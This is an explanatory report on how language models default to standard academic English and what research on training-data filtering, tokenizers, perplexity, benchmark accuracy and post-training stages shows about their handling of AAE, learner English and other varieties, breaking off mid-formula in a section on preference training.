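# Standard Academic English as the Default in Language Models: Effects on Multilingual Students

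## What is standard academic English, and which students write differently?

Standard academic English is the codified grammar, spelling and formal style that schools and universities expect in written work. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, write something close to it by default. Schools now use the same models to edit, score and comment on student writing, and some researchers think this disadvantages part of the class. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) write in *Marked Pedagogies* that language models "privilege standard academic English", and that this marginalizes multilingual students who write in other ways and adds to "digital mono-languaging", roughly the pressure from digital tools to use one language, or one standard form of it, at a time.

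That sentence comes from the paper's review of earlier work. The experiment in the same paper tested something narrower, namely whether feedback on an essay changes when the prompt describes the student differently. So the charge still needs checking, and it is easier to check in pieces:

1. What models write. If nobody asks for a particular kind of English, does the model fall back on the standard?
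2. How models treat students' writing. Given two essays with the same ideas and different grammar, does a model grade, edit or flag them differently?
3. What educational products assume. Does the software that schools buy (US districts are piloting Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo, among others) take for granted that an essay has one correct form and one language?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A teacher who speaks only standard English can still grade an essay fairly on its argument, and perhaps a model can too. A fair model could also be used in a product whose rubric deducts a point for every missing *-s*.

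### The standard and where it came from

Linguists call any form of a language with systematic rules a *variety*, whether or not it is standard. Singapore English and African American English (AAE) are both varieties. Standard English is also a variety, but it is the one that dictionaries and grammar books describe and examiners expect people to use.

The linguist Einar Haugen's 1966 account of how one variety becomes the standard is still useful. A society selects a variety, usually that of people with power. Scholars codify it by fixing its spellings and rules. Writers extend it to law, science and schooling, and in time even people who don't speak it accept it as the norm. Standard English began roughly as the written usage of London and the court. Printers spread it from the late fifteenth century, and in the eighteenth, Samuel Johnson's dictionary and Robert Lowth's grammar set down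 much of what schools later taught. It wasn't chosen for being clearer or more logical than other varieties. Some speakers in East Anglia, in the east of England, still leave the *-s* off verbs after *he* and *she*, and if the court had been there, textbooks might well teach children to write *she want*.

Standard language ideology is the belief that one variety of a language is correct and the others are faulty versions of it. James and Lesley Milroy's *Authority in Language* (1985) treats a standard as an idea in people's minds, a set of norms that real usage follows more or less closely. Most later work repeats Rosina Lippi-Green's definition of the ideology as a bias towards an "abstracted, idealized, homogenous spoken language" that institutions impose from above. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (Smith, Fleisig and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to language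 models. On this view, no real community speaks the standard, and all varieties are equally capable of expression, so their ranking reflects the standing of their speakers.

The argument is strongest for speech, which is what Lippi-Green's definition is about. The written standard has a firmer existence. A student can look up whether *definately* is a spelling, and every dictionary will give the same answer. It is quite possible to think the written standard real, useful and worth teaching while rejecting the belief that anyone who writes otherwise has written bad English. (Whether schools should insist on it is a further dispute.)

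The word *academic* refers to a register, which is a way of using language that suits a situation, whereas a variety goes with a group of people. Cavnar (2023), in *Chinese International Students' Academic Writing*, lists the usual features of the academic register as long words of Greek and Latin origin, long and complicated sentences, stock phrases such as "the fact that", linking phrases, and conventional ways of taking a stance towards readers and sources. Historians and computer scientists want different mixtures of these, and Cavnar concludes that no single definition will hold, which matters for anyone trying to automate the grading of academic English. Cavnar interviewed 14 Chinese students and 17 people on campus they discussed their writing with, and found that when instructors did not state their criteria, a monolingual norm tended to become the tacit criterion.

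Register and variety can change independently. *Running late, save me a seat* is standard English but isn't academic, while an essay in AAE grammar can be academic, with a thesis, evidence and careful hedging. No child grows up speaking the academic register, so every student has to learn it at school, though some start much closer to it than others.

### Four sentences

Learner English, established non-standard varieties and writing that mixes languages have different causes, though people who write about language models and students often group them together.

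| Sentence | Kind of writing | In standard academic English |
|---|---|---|
| Last year, I write a letter. | Learner English | Last year, I wrote a letter. |
| They be waking up too early. | AAE | They usually wake up too early. |
| Your parcel stuck at customs. | Singapore English | Your parcel is stuck at customs. |
| We finished the project, pero the conclusion todavía no está lista. | Mixed Spanish and English | We finished the project, but the conclusion is not ready yet. |

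The letter sentence comes from Cavnar's dissertation. The AAE and Singapore sentences come from *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English and listed the distinctive features of each. The mixed sentence is made up.

Chinese verbs don't change form for tense, and *last year* already shows when something happened, so a student whose first language (L1) is Chinese has some reason to use *write* instead of *wrote* after it. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026), a paper on whether language models can replace language teachers, cites the linguist Pit Corder's 1967 argument that a learner's errors are evidence of the system the learner is building. The same student may later write *writed*, and then *wrote*. Corder's argument also implies that an error-free page is poor evidence that a student has learned the rule,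 because the student may only be imitating correct forms.

Learner English can also stand out even when it contains no errors. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026) used a language model to revise 3,830 pieces of writing by 120 Japanese junior high school students, once to correct the errors literally and once to make the English idiomatic. The students had marked trouble with definite articles, the third-person *-s*, and *would* and *could*. But they also relied heavily on the simple present, plain subject-verb-object sentences and *can*, and used far fewer *-ing* forms than the idiomatic versions did. A teacher who counts only errors would miss these patterns. Because a language model wrote the idiomatic versions, the differences partly reflect how that model writes.

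The AAE sentence is correct by the rules of AAE, in which *be* in this position marks something that happens repeatedly. A tool that "corrects" it to *They are waking up too early* changes the meaning, since the new sentence could describe only this week. Standard English needs a word such as *usually* to keep the original meaning.

The Singapore sentence, from a collection of text messages, drops *is*. Fleisig and colleagues list this as a regular option in that variety. AAE also allows it, as in *You cool* from their data. The person who typed the Singapore sentence may have spoken English since infancy and may well include the *is* in an exam, so it would be wrong to call them a learner or "non-native".

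The project with the unfinished conclusion follows English grammar in its English part and Spanish grammar in its Spanish part, and a reader who knows both languages can easily understand it. Drawing on all one's languages together like this is called translanguaging, as is a teaching approach that encourages it. *Stop Trying to Standardize Your Students' Language* (Obeso, 2019) describes a girl at a Los Angeles homework club who made plans with her mother in Spanish, did her homework in English and talked to her friends in both. This is an anecdote from a former teacher's opinion piece, but most people who have worked in such a school will know students like her. A newcomer may also switch languages because they don't know the English word, and the two cases can look identical on the page.

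The boundaries between these kinds are also unclear. Cavnar would dispute the label on the letter sentence, because the dissertation treats unmarked tense as a feature of Chinese English, a systematic variety that American instructors mistake for a set of errors. This view has some merit, since Singapore English also grew out of generations of people learning English. One workable test is whether a community keeps using a form among its members and passes it on to its children. Singapore English easily meets this test. Whether Chinese English does is an open question, but a student who switches from *write* to *wrote* within a year looks like a learner either way.

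### "She want harder problems"

Now suppose an eighth-grader, describing a classmate, writes *she want harder problems*. Where did the *-s* go?

The writer may speak AAE, where verbs after *he* and *she* can appear without the *-s* ending. Fleisig and colleagues found the same pattern in Jamaican English (*He don't know*) and Singapore English (*Tomorrow never come*). The writer may also be an English learner, as the Japanese students' trouble with this ending suggests. Younger children are even harder to place, because a child growing up with AAE may drop the ending as a normal part of development, as a feature of AAE grammar, or both.

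Those four words don't distinguish the cases. A tool that has only the text can at best guess which is more likely, and that depends on the school. If 30 pupils who speak AAE and 10 English learners all leave off the *-s* half the time, and write equally often about what other people want, a bare *want* comes from an AAE speaker three times in four. In a school with the numbers reversed, the same sentence comes from a learner three times in four.

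A longer text helps somewhat. A few uses of habitual *be* would point strongly to AAE. Missing articles would be much weaker evidence, because they are a common difficulty for learners and also a regular feature of Indian, Kenyan, Nigerian and Jamaican English in Fleisig and colleagues' lists. Some students also belong in both groups. *English Learners in Public Schools* (2024), a federal count from NCES, includes 213,800 Black English learners. A Haitian teenager who picks up English from friends who speak AAE could write *she want* both because they are still learning English and because AAE allows that form.

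The standard form is *wants* in every case, so the edit is the same, but the reason a student wrote something else matters a great deal for teaching. The learner lacks the rule and needs to practise it. The AAE speaker already follows a rule, and needs to know that school writing follows a different one and when to use each. Telling students "This is incorrect English" teaches the learner little and is false for the AAE speaker.

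### Who counts as an English learner

A multilingual student is anyone who uses more than one language, whatever their level of English. "English learner" is an administrative term for a student whom a school has designated as still acquiring English. To identify these students, schools usually begin with a questionnaire about the languages spoken at home. Forty-eight states told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that they use the federal government's suggested questions, though 40 of them had changed the questions, added others, or both. Schools then give a screening test to students identified through the questionnaire.

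According to NCES, US public schools had 5.3 million English learners in fall 2021, or 10.6 percent of all students, up from 4.6 million, or 9.4 percent, ten years earlier. *Information ELevated* (2025), from NCELA, the federal clearinghouse on English learners, gives the exact figure for that school year as 5,264,304. These numbers are getting old, but people still use them. For example, the Migration Policy Institute's *English Learners in K-12 Education by State* presents them alongside census data from 2024.

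The share of students who are English learners varies widely by state and grade. It was 20.2 percent in Texas and 0.8 percent in West Virginia, and it fell from 14.7 percent in kindergarten to 6.1 percent in twelfth grade. The decline across grades is consistent with students reaching proficiency and losing the label, since NCES does not count former English learners. About three-quarters of English learners reported Spanish as their home language. Arabic was second and English was third, with nearly 117,000 students reporting English. NCES suggests that these may be children in multilingual households or adopted children who grew up with another language.

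Multilingual students are a much larger group than English learners. The California Department of Education reported that in fall 2022, 19 percent of the state's public school students were English learners, while 39.5 percent spoke a language other than English at home. A finding about English learners covers perhaps half of the state's multilingual students, the half less proficient in English. There is no comparable count of AAE speakers because schools have no such designation for students. Fleisig and colleagues had to use the whole African American population as a rough upper limit on the number of speakers, and noted that the two groups are not the same.

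Most English learners write in ordinary classrooms. *How Schools Serve English Learners Today, in Charts* (Najarro and Harwin, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of more than 1,100 educators who work with these students. Most respondents said that general education teachers, who spend the most time with English learners, do not regularly build language development into their lessons. Among general education teachers with English learners in class, 44 percent described these students as behind because they are not proficient in English, and 56 percent as ahead because they speak more than one language. An overstretched school might welcome software that comments on grammar.

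### How a model is made, and what surprises it

A language model comes about in roughly four steps.

1. Engineers gather an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. *Harder* might be a single token and *translanguaging* several.
2. The model takes in a stretch of text and gives every token it knows a probability of coming next. A program compares this with the token that really came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the real one would have got a little more probability. This goes on over trillions of tokens. At the end the model can continue almost any text, in something like the style in which the text began.
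3. People, and these days often other models, write example conversations in which a question gets a good reply. Engineers train the model to predict those replies, which turns a continuer of texts into an assistant.
4. Raters compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to score replies as the raters would, and then adjust the first model so that its replies earn higher scores. This is preference training.

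Standard English could become a language model's default at several stages of training. The collected text may contain little else, the example replies may all use it, or the raters may prefer it.

Step 2 also yields a measurement that researchers use constantly. Perplexity is how surprising a text is to a model. To compute it, take the probability that the model gave to each token as it arrived, multiply these together, and correct for length:

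perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

In an invented example that counts each word as one token, a model gives the four words of *she wants harder problems* probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Their product is 0.005, and the perplexity is about 3.8, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the sentence has *want* instead of *wants*, with a probability of 0.002, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 11.9.

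One missing letter tripled the perplexity only because the text is four words long. In a 400-word essay, one equally improbable word would raise perplexity by about 1 percent, and ten would raise it by about 12 percent. Perplexity also depends on the model and the preceding text. A model trained on plenty of AAE should assign *she want* a fairly high probability after three sentences of AAE.

Low perplexity means that a text is predictable to a model, not that it is good. Missing word endings raise the perplexity of learner English, while a reliance on common words and plain sentences, like the Japanese students', lowers it. The direction is clearer for AAE. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all old models by now, had higher perplexity on AAE, which is usually taken to mean that they had more difficulty understanding it.

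## What do models learn about other varieties of English from training text?

A model can learn AAE or Singapore English only from text that contains it. Engineers discard most of the web before training because much of it is spam, pornography, navigation menus and copies of other pages. Nobody can read billions of pages, so engineers filter them with programs, and each program needs a rule for telling good text from bad.

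### Which pages get in

In 2020, OpenAI trained a simple classifier for GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as examples of good text and random web pages as examples of bad text. The classifier learned which words and phrases distinguish the two, then scored other pages by how closely they resembled the good examples.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas got higher scores. Each effect was modest. Scores were one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high, and school and area characteristics together explained about 14 percent of the variation between schools. Topic mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above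 pieces about food, and articles that used *I* or *you* scored about 5 points lower.

They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for people with other first languages. The filter barely distinguished strong essays from weak ones, with a correlation of only 0.12 between its scores and the examiners'. Its scores seem to have depended much less on a learner's level of English than on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored 67 points above essays on the baseline question, while essays on group travel, which tend to draw on personal experience, scored low.

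Google used a cruder filter, a blocklist, to make C4, a cleaned-up copy of part of the web. It removed every page containing any word on a list of "bad" words, including *sex*. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed 42 percent of the pages they classed as AAE and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed pages, only 31 percent belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science or law.

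Blocklists are a fairly small part of the reason models see so little AAE. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted AAE documents in 12 open training corpora. AAE made up 0.07 percent of C4 and 0.11 percent of the version without the blocklist. The highest share in any corpus was 0.18 percent, in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. The lowest was 0.0009 percent, or about 16,000 of 1.8 billion documents, in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only web pages with educational content.

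All these counts rest on one classifier, though, and it doesn't identify AAE very accurately. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built it for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) by combining the words in tweets with census data on race for the places the tweets came from. Deas and colleagues asked three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics to check C4 pages that the classifier had labelled AAE. Of the pages it labelled with 50 to 60 percent confidence, 45 percent contained identifiable AAE features. Of those it labelled with more than 90 percent confidence, only 23 percent did, and many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

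Some of the text that does have AAE features also poorly represents how people speak. The annotators thought native speakers were unlikely to have written 51 percent of it. Most of that looked machine-generated, and some came from companies trying to sound cool on social media. About 12 percent of the C4 pages labelled AAE shared passages of at least eight tokens with hip hop lyrics.

The classifier's weakness also affects another finding from Deas and colleagues, that 13 of 16 automatic filters were more likely to remove AAE than what they call White Mainstream English. They tested the filters on RedPajama-v2 pages that the classifier had labeled with at least 80 percent confidence, the same range in which it had done badly on C4. Some of the filters may therefore have been correctly rejecting keyword spam. When the team tested the filters on real AAE conversations, lyrics and tweets, 11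 of the 16 were more likely to keep the conversations than the lyrics or tweets, but the web has few transcripts of ordinary AAE conversation for filters to keep.

Filtering has changed since GPT-3. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a recent filtering process in unusual detail. The process started with 252.6 billion web documents.

1. Simple rules removed 84.6 percent of them. These rules covered spam and adult sites, documents of extreme length, repetitive text, and documents with no English.
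2. Removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion.
3. Two classifiers sorted what was left, one by topic and one by quality.
4. The engineers dropped the documents with the lowest quality scores and repeated those with the highest. In the paper's example, the bottom 40 percent disappears and the top 5 percent goes in seven times.

A blocklist of adult websites should do less damage to AAE than C4's word list, because a single rude word no longer removes a whole page. The quality score could do more damage. Its examples of good text came from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from three collections of chatbot conversations. Olmo's engineers adapted this method from DCLM, an earlier open corpus. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that DCLM's examples of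 good text are mostly instructions, questions and answers rather than Wikipedia or books.

The classifier therefore favors text that resembles what a chatbot or a popular Reddit explainer writes. If chatbots write standard English by default, their output helps select the text that the next models learn from. This loop is plausible, but *Olmo 3* gives no figures for AAE. Counts by Deas and colleagues hint at such an effect, with AAE making up 0.01 percent of DCLM's filtered corpus and 0.12 percent of RefinedWeb, a corpus much like the one that supplied DCLM's examples of bad text. The classifier may explain only part of this gap, because the two corpora differ in other ways too.

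A variety can also be scarce in training text without being stigmatized. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) searched six corpora for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. When a word had two spellings, the American one accounted for 73 percent of uses in Wikipedia and 87 percent in a corpus of books. Many students in India and Nigeria learn British conventions at school, so even a standard essay from one of them contains forms that are less common in training text.

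### How a tokenizer cuts up *buildin'*

Training text also shapes the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The most common method starts from very small pieces and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often. Frequent words therefore become single tokens, and rare ones stay split into several. *Building* might be one token, while *buildin'* might be three (*build*, *in* and the apostrophe). More tokens take more computing, and users pay more when companies charge by the token.

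Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for disadvantages of this kind at each stage of a model's development, using texts that mean the same thing in two varieties. They came from three collections:

- ParallelAAVE has tweets in AAE, which people rewrote in standard English.
- Multi-VALUE is a program that rewrites standard English by grammatical rules. Yang used its versions of short passages in AAE and in Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singapore English.
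- ReDial has reasoning questions on maths, logic, programming and planning, in standard English and in AAE that people wrote. Yang corrected and reassembled it, ending up with 1,200 questions.

Yang first checked that the paired texts match in meaning, using an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, unrelated texts scored 0.41 on average, the tweets and their rewrites 0.92, and the rule-generated pairs above 0.98. The last figure isn't very strong evidence, since the program changes only a few words per sentence. The figure for the tweets is better evidence, because people reworded them more freely.

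Yang then ran the texts through seven tokenizers, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. On the tweets, AAE took 0.07 more tokens per word than standard English. That is about 28 extra tokens in a 400-word essay, which hardly anyone would notice on a bill. Appalachian and Chicano English also took more tokens than the standard, but Indian and Singapore English took fewer. A likely reason is that these two varieties can leave out words that standard English requires, as in *Your parcel stuck at customs*. Yang notes that the ranking loosely follows the incomes of each variety's speakers, but with only five varieties and rough proxies for income, this could easily be a coincidence.

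British English is at a similar disadvantage. Nayeem and Rafiei found that British vocabulary took 13 to 19 percent more tokens than the American equivalents in the nine tokenizers they checked. One of the nine belongs to a model developed in Britain, and it splits every word on their list exactly as GPT-4's tokenizer does.

To test whether the tokenizer's cuts make models worse at answering questions, Yang gave nine small open models the ReDial questions one character at a time, so that *building* was split into as many pieces as any other word of its length. The models were versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. If the cuts were causing the models to do worse in AAE, the gap in accuracy should have shrunk. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, about what chance would produce. A simple classifier could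 still identify the variety of the input from a model's internal state at least 86 percent of the time.

This rules out only one way the tokenizer could be at fault. All nine models learned English from ordinary tokens, which may have affected what they learned. Testing that would require training two models from scratch with different tokenizers, and Yang did not train any models.

### The same question with 1.75 times the perplexity

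Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = e^loss

A *difference* in loss between two texts therefore corresponds to a *ratio* between their perplexities. Yang measured the loss on both versions of the ReDial questions in nine base models, which have not yet had the later training that makes a model an assistant. All nine had a higher loss on the AAE version, by a mean of 0.56 nats (the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms). Since e^0.56 ≈ 1.75, the AAE text has about 1.75 times the perplexity of the standard version. A typical token in the AAE version therefore gets about 57 percent of the probability of a typical token in the standard one. Across the nine models, the gap ranged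 from 0.47 to 0.66 nats, which corresponds to 1.6 to 1.9 times the perplexity.

All the rule-generated varieties except Chicano English had larger gaps. Compared with the standard originals, the median perplexity was 4.9 times as high for Singapore English, 4.0 times for Indian English, 3.1 times for AAE, 2.1 times for Appalachian English and 1.5 times for Chicano English. Singapore and Indian English had the fewest tokens but were the least predictable, so token counts alone would have been misleading. These ratios probably exaggerate the effect for a real essay from Singapore, because the program is designed to use uncommon features more often than speakers do. Still, when Nayeem and Rafiei changed only one American form to a British one and kept the number of tokens equal, all ten models they tested had a higher loss on the British sentence.

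Yang's oddest result is that a question and its AAE version had less similar gradients, on average, than unrelated questions in standard English. A text's gradient is the list of small changes, one for each model parameter, that would make the text more probable, so training on texts with similar gradients changes the model in similar ways. The average similarity was 0.35 for a question and its AAE version, which have the same content, and 0.57 for unrelated standard English questions. Deleting 15 percent of the letters in a standard English question produced almost the same figure as AAE, 0.36.

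This result shows that a lesson in standard English can't be assumed to carry over to AAE. Yang concludes that AAE text is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text, but that goes further than the result supports. A text's effect on a model during training depends on its wording as well as its content, so AAE sentences should affect a model differently if it needs to learn AAE grammar. Questions in the same benchmark can also resemble each other. ReDial's planning problems share stock sentences about the order of steps, which may have raised the figure for unrelated questions. A proper test of whether lessons carry over would train a model on one version of the text and test it on the other.

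### Does it lead to wrong answers?

Yang tested eight models on ReDial, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. They were GPT-5.5, the smaller GPT-5.5 Mini, and two models each from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. All 16 comparisons favoured standard English, by 1.5 to 5.7 points. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell 3.09 points, from 91.1 percent in standard English to 88.0 percent in dialect. Its wrong answers therefore rose from 8.9 percent to 12.0 percent, an increase of about a third.

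The nine small models from the character test also lost 3.09 points on AAE. In Yang's comparison, the same models lost only 0.04 to 1.23 points with various kinds of random typing noise or translation into six other languages. Yet deleting 15 percent of the letters had raised perplexity more than AAE did (2.06 times against 1.65, using medians), so perplexity can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps training text contains plenty of misspelled maths problems and very few in AAE. Some of the AAE versions may also blur a detail of the question, which a typo is less likely to do. Yang gives no scores for people who attempted both versions, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is due to the models.

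The best figures for varieties other than AAE come from Pan, Choi and colleagues' *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025). They used Multi-VALUE to rewrite the questions, but not the answer options, in three multiple-choice benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU (questions on 57 subjects). They tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini, which are all small and now old. The table gives the change in accuracy from standard English, in percentage points.

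| Variety | Gemma-2B, BoolQ | Mistral 7B, BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | GPT-4o-mini, SciQ | GPT-4o-mini, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano English | +0.7 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −6.1 |
| Appalachian English | −0.4 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.8 |
| Southern US English | −2.1 | −2.1 | −1.9 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| AAE | −3.6 | −2.8 | −1.9 | −0.7 | −2.3 |
| Indian English | −3.2 | −4.2 | −2.3 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
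| Singapore English | −4.8 | −5.6 | −3.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 |

The figure of −6.1 for Chicano English is probably misleading. Each row covers only the questions that the program could change, and for Chicano English that was 6,772 of the 11,672 MMLU questions. Those 6,772 may have been harder than the rest. The rows for Indian and Singapore English cover almost every question, so comparing them with standard English is fairly safe.

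Pan and colleagues put more weight on a second measure, which counts only the questions a model answered correctly in standard English. The falls are much larger on this measure, and include the "up to" 20 percent in the paper's abstract. But the measure can only go down, because it leaves out questions the model gets right *only* in the other variety. A model that guesses will also get some questions right by luck in standard English and then miss them on any rewording. Gemma-2B's accuracy on MMLU was 34.1 percent in both standard English and Singapore English, but its score on the second measure fell by 21.6 points.

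The paper is more useful on grammar. Pan and colleagues applied rules one at a time to see which ones lowered accuracy. Three stood out: *it* in place of *there* (*It's a hole in the roof*), leaving out *is* before a noun (*She a doctor*), and *y'all*. On the questions where it applied, each of these rules accounted for at least 45 percent of the accuracy lost to the whole variety, and for 64 to 85 percent in AAE, Appalachian and Southern English. Engineers might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by adding practice questions that contain these constructions. However, the paper cites earlier research in which AAE written by people lowered accuracy more than Multi-VALUE's imitation did, so a fix that works on generated text may not be enough for real users.

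Deleting *the*, however, rarely reduced accuracy, which is mildly encouraging for English learners, who often leave it out. This was the closest either benchmark study came to testing learner English, but removing every *the* from an otherwise correct question doesn't reproduce the mix of errors learners make. A learner may drop one article, add an unnecessary one and put the verb in the wrong tense in the same sentence.

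## Which stage of training makes a model reply in standard English?

In 2024, Fleisig and colleagues studied how ChatGPT answers people who don't write standard English. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo reply to about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English, mostly letters, social media posts and texts about everyday life. They then counted how often ten distinctive features of each variety reappeared in the replies. The rate was 78 percent for standard American English and 72 percent for standard British English. It was 16 percent for Indian English, 13 for Nigerian, 10 for Kenyan, and between 2 and 4 for African American, Irish, Scottish, Singapore and Jamaican English. Much of what the model kept was vocabulary repeated from the message, such as *nyama choma*, a Kenyan dish of roast meat.

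The 78 percent is weaker evidence than it seems because the American features included the *-s* on verbs after *he* and *she*, which appears in almost any standard English reply, whoever wrote the message. The low figures and the spelling results are harder to dismiss. About 45 percent of the British messages contained distinctively British spellings, but only about 5 percent of the replies to them did.

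Native speakers of each variety also rated the replies. On average, they rated replies to the eight non-standard varieties 19 percent more stereotyping and 15 percent more condescending than replies to the two standard ones. Asking GPT-3.5 to imitate the writer's style made the stereotyping worse. When GPT-4 did the same, its replies showed better comprehension and more warmth than GPT-3.5's, but 18 percent more stereotyping. One rater from Singapore called an exaggerated reply "slightly cringeworthy".

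Both models are long out of date. Testing a finished chatbot also can't reveal which stage of training made it reply in standard English, because every stage has already affected how it replies.

### Ten models, stage by stage

In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of later training. The base models first went through supervised fine-tuning on example replies. For the preference stage, all ten used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the better reply in each pair relative to the worse one without using a reward model. Most then went through a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems.

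The researchers prepared 287 requests for things such as advice, explanations and stories. They used rules to rewrite each one in British, Australian, Appalachian and Singapore English, AAE and Nigerian Pidgin, as well as in informal and formal standard English. One AAE request mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies". At every stage of training, each model answered these versions and the same requests written in standard American English.

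To score the answers, Kou and colleagues compare two differences. One is how much the replies to the twins differ in their use of a variety's features. The other is how much the requests themselves differ:

convergence ratio = (rate in replies to the variety − rate in replies to the standard twin) / (rate in the variety requests − rate in the standard twins)

Suppose the British requests contain 2 British spellings per 100 words and the matching American requests contain none. The replies contain 0.40 per 100 words when the request was British and 0.06 when it was American. The ratio is the difference between the replies divided by the difference between the requests, or 0.34 / 2 = 0.17. A model that ignored the user's spelling would score 0, and one whose replies differed as much as the requests would score 1. For AAE, the rate is instead the number of times a feature occurs divided by the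 number of places where it could have occurred. Stretches of four or more words copied from the request don't count.

The invented example comes out close to the real figure for the base version of OLMo-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3. These are the ratios for British spelling in the seven models whose base version was available:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
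|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.166 | 0.078 | 0.059 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.099 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.066 |

No single stage of training accounts for the shift to standard English. Supervised fine-tuning contributed more to it than preference training did in five of the seven models, though slightly less in OLMo-2-7B. The final reinforcement learning stage had little effect (OLMo-2-7B went from 0.058 to 0.060).

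The first step in the table is less certain than the second. A base model doesn't expect a conversation, so the researchers wrote the request as a transcript between a user and an assistant, and other layouts give different numbers. For OLMo-2-7B, the base figure ranges from 0.136 to 0.174 depending on the layout, always above the 0.120 at the next stage. The ratio fell in every layout for three of the six models tested in all three layouts. The preference stage doesn't have this problem because the layout stays the same. The ratio fell there in nine of the ten models. Matching of informal English fell in all ten, but a formal request still got a more formal answer after preference training.

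### There was little AAE to lose

AAE doesn't follow the same pattern. In the transcript layout, the base version of OLMo-2-7B matched AAE at 0.001, essentially not at all. The researchers' main figure of 0.022 comes from a different layout, in which the model continues the user's text. The figure for British spelling in that layout is 0.136. In both layouts, the base model matched British spelling far more than AAE grammar, and after supervised fine-tuning the AAE figure was near zero. This isn't very surprising, since training text contains so little AAE.

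Kou and colleagues got somewhat different results when they repeated the test with real AAE, using 225 tweets by AAE writers paired with human-written standard English versions. The base model scored 0.080 when it continued the text and 0.150 in the layout that the finished chatbot uses, but still almost zero in a transcript layout. After supervised fine-tuning, the score was 0.008. Rule-made AAE may therefore understate the effect in base models, and with the tweets, supervised fine-tuning removes most of it.

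The AAE score also leaves out two of the best-known features, a missing *-s* and a missing *is*, because the software for detecting them wrongly flagged more than half of the standard English replies from some models. A phrase such as *she want harder problems* would therefore have added nothing to a reply's score. The score does count *ain't*, *y'all*, double negatives, *done* as in *she done finished*, and forms such as *finna*, but a model giving advice about theatre tickets has few natural occasions to use a word like *ain't*.

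The models can still produce AAE features, though. When the instructions named AAE and asked for a reply in the same variety, OLMo-2-7B produced its features at 0.567 of the rate in authentic AAE text, compared with 0.009 by default. Tülu-3-8B reached 0.588 and OLMo-3-7B reached 0.411. These figures are corrected for the software's mistakes, but the correction is based on a small human check that included only seven detected features. They also measure only how often the features appear, not whether an AAE speaker would find the result convincing. A vaguer instruction to match the user's style had almost no effect on AAE, though it nearly doubled the matching of British spelling, to 0.104. In practice, a student who wants AAE dialogue in a story has to ask for it by name.

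Commercial chatbots score similarly on AAE. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues put 100 of the requests to five of them, including GPT-5.3-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which weren't their makers' newest models. None scored above 0.009 on AAE. They scored 0.089 to 0.207 on British spelling and 0.116 to 0.502 on Nigerian Pidgin, where they scored far higher than any of the open models after training. So training doesn't inevitably produce the default. Nobody outside the companies knows what they did differently with Nigerian Pidgin, or whether they did it on purpose.

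### What the preference stage favours

Two models can give everyone the same standard English and still have learned different things on the way there. To look for this, Kou and colleagues compared each model just before and just after a training stage. They took a pair of replies with the same content, one matching the user's variety (*your sister, who keep dragging you*) and one in standard English (*who keeps dragging you*). Then they calculated how much the stage had raised or lowered the probability of each:

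matching bonus = (change for the matching reply − change for the standard reply, after a request in the variety) − (the same difference, after the standard request)

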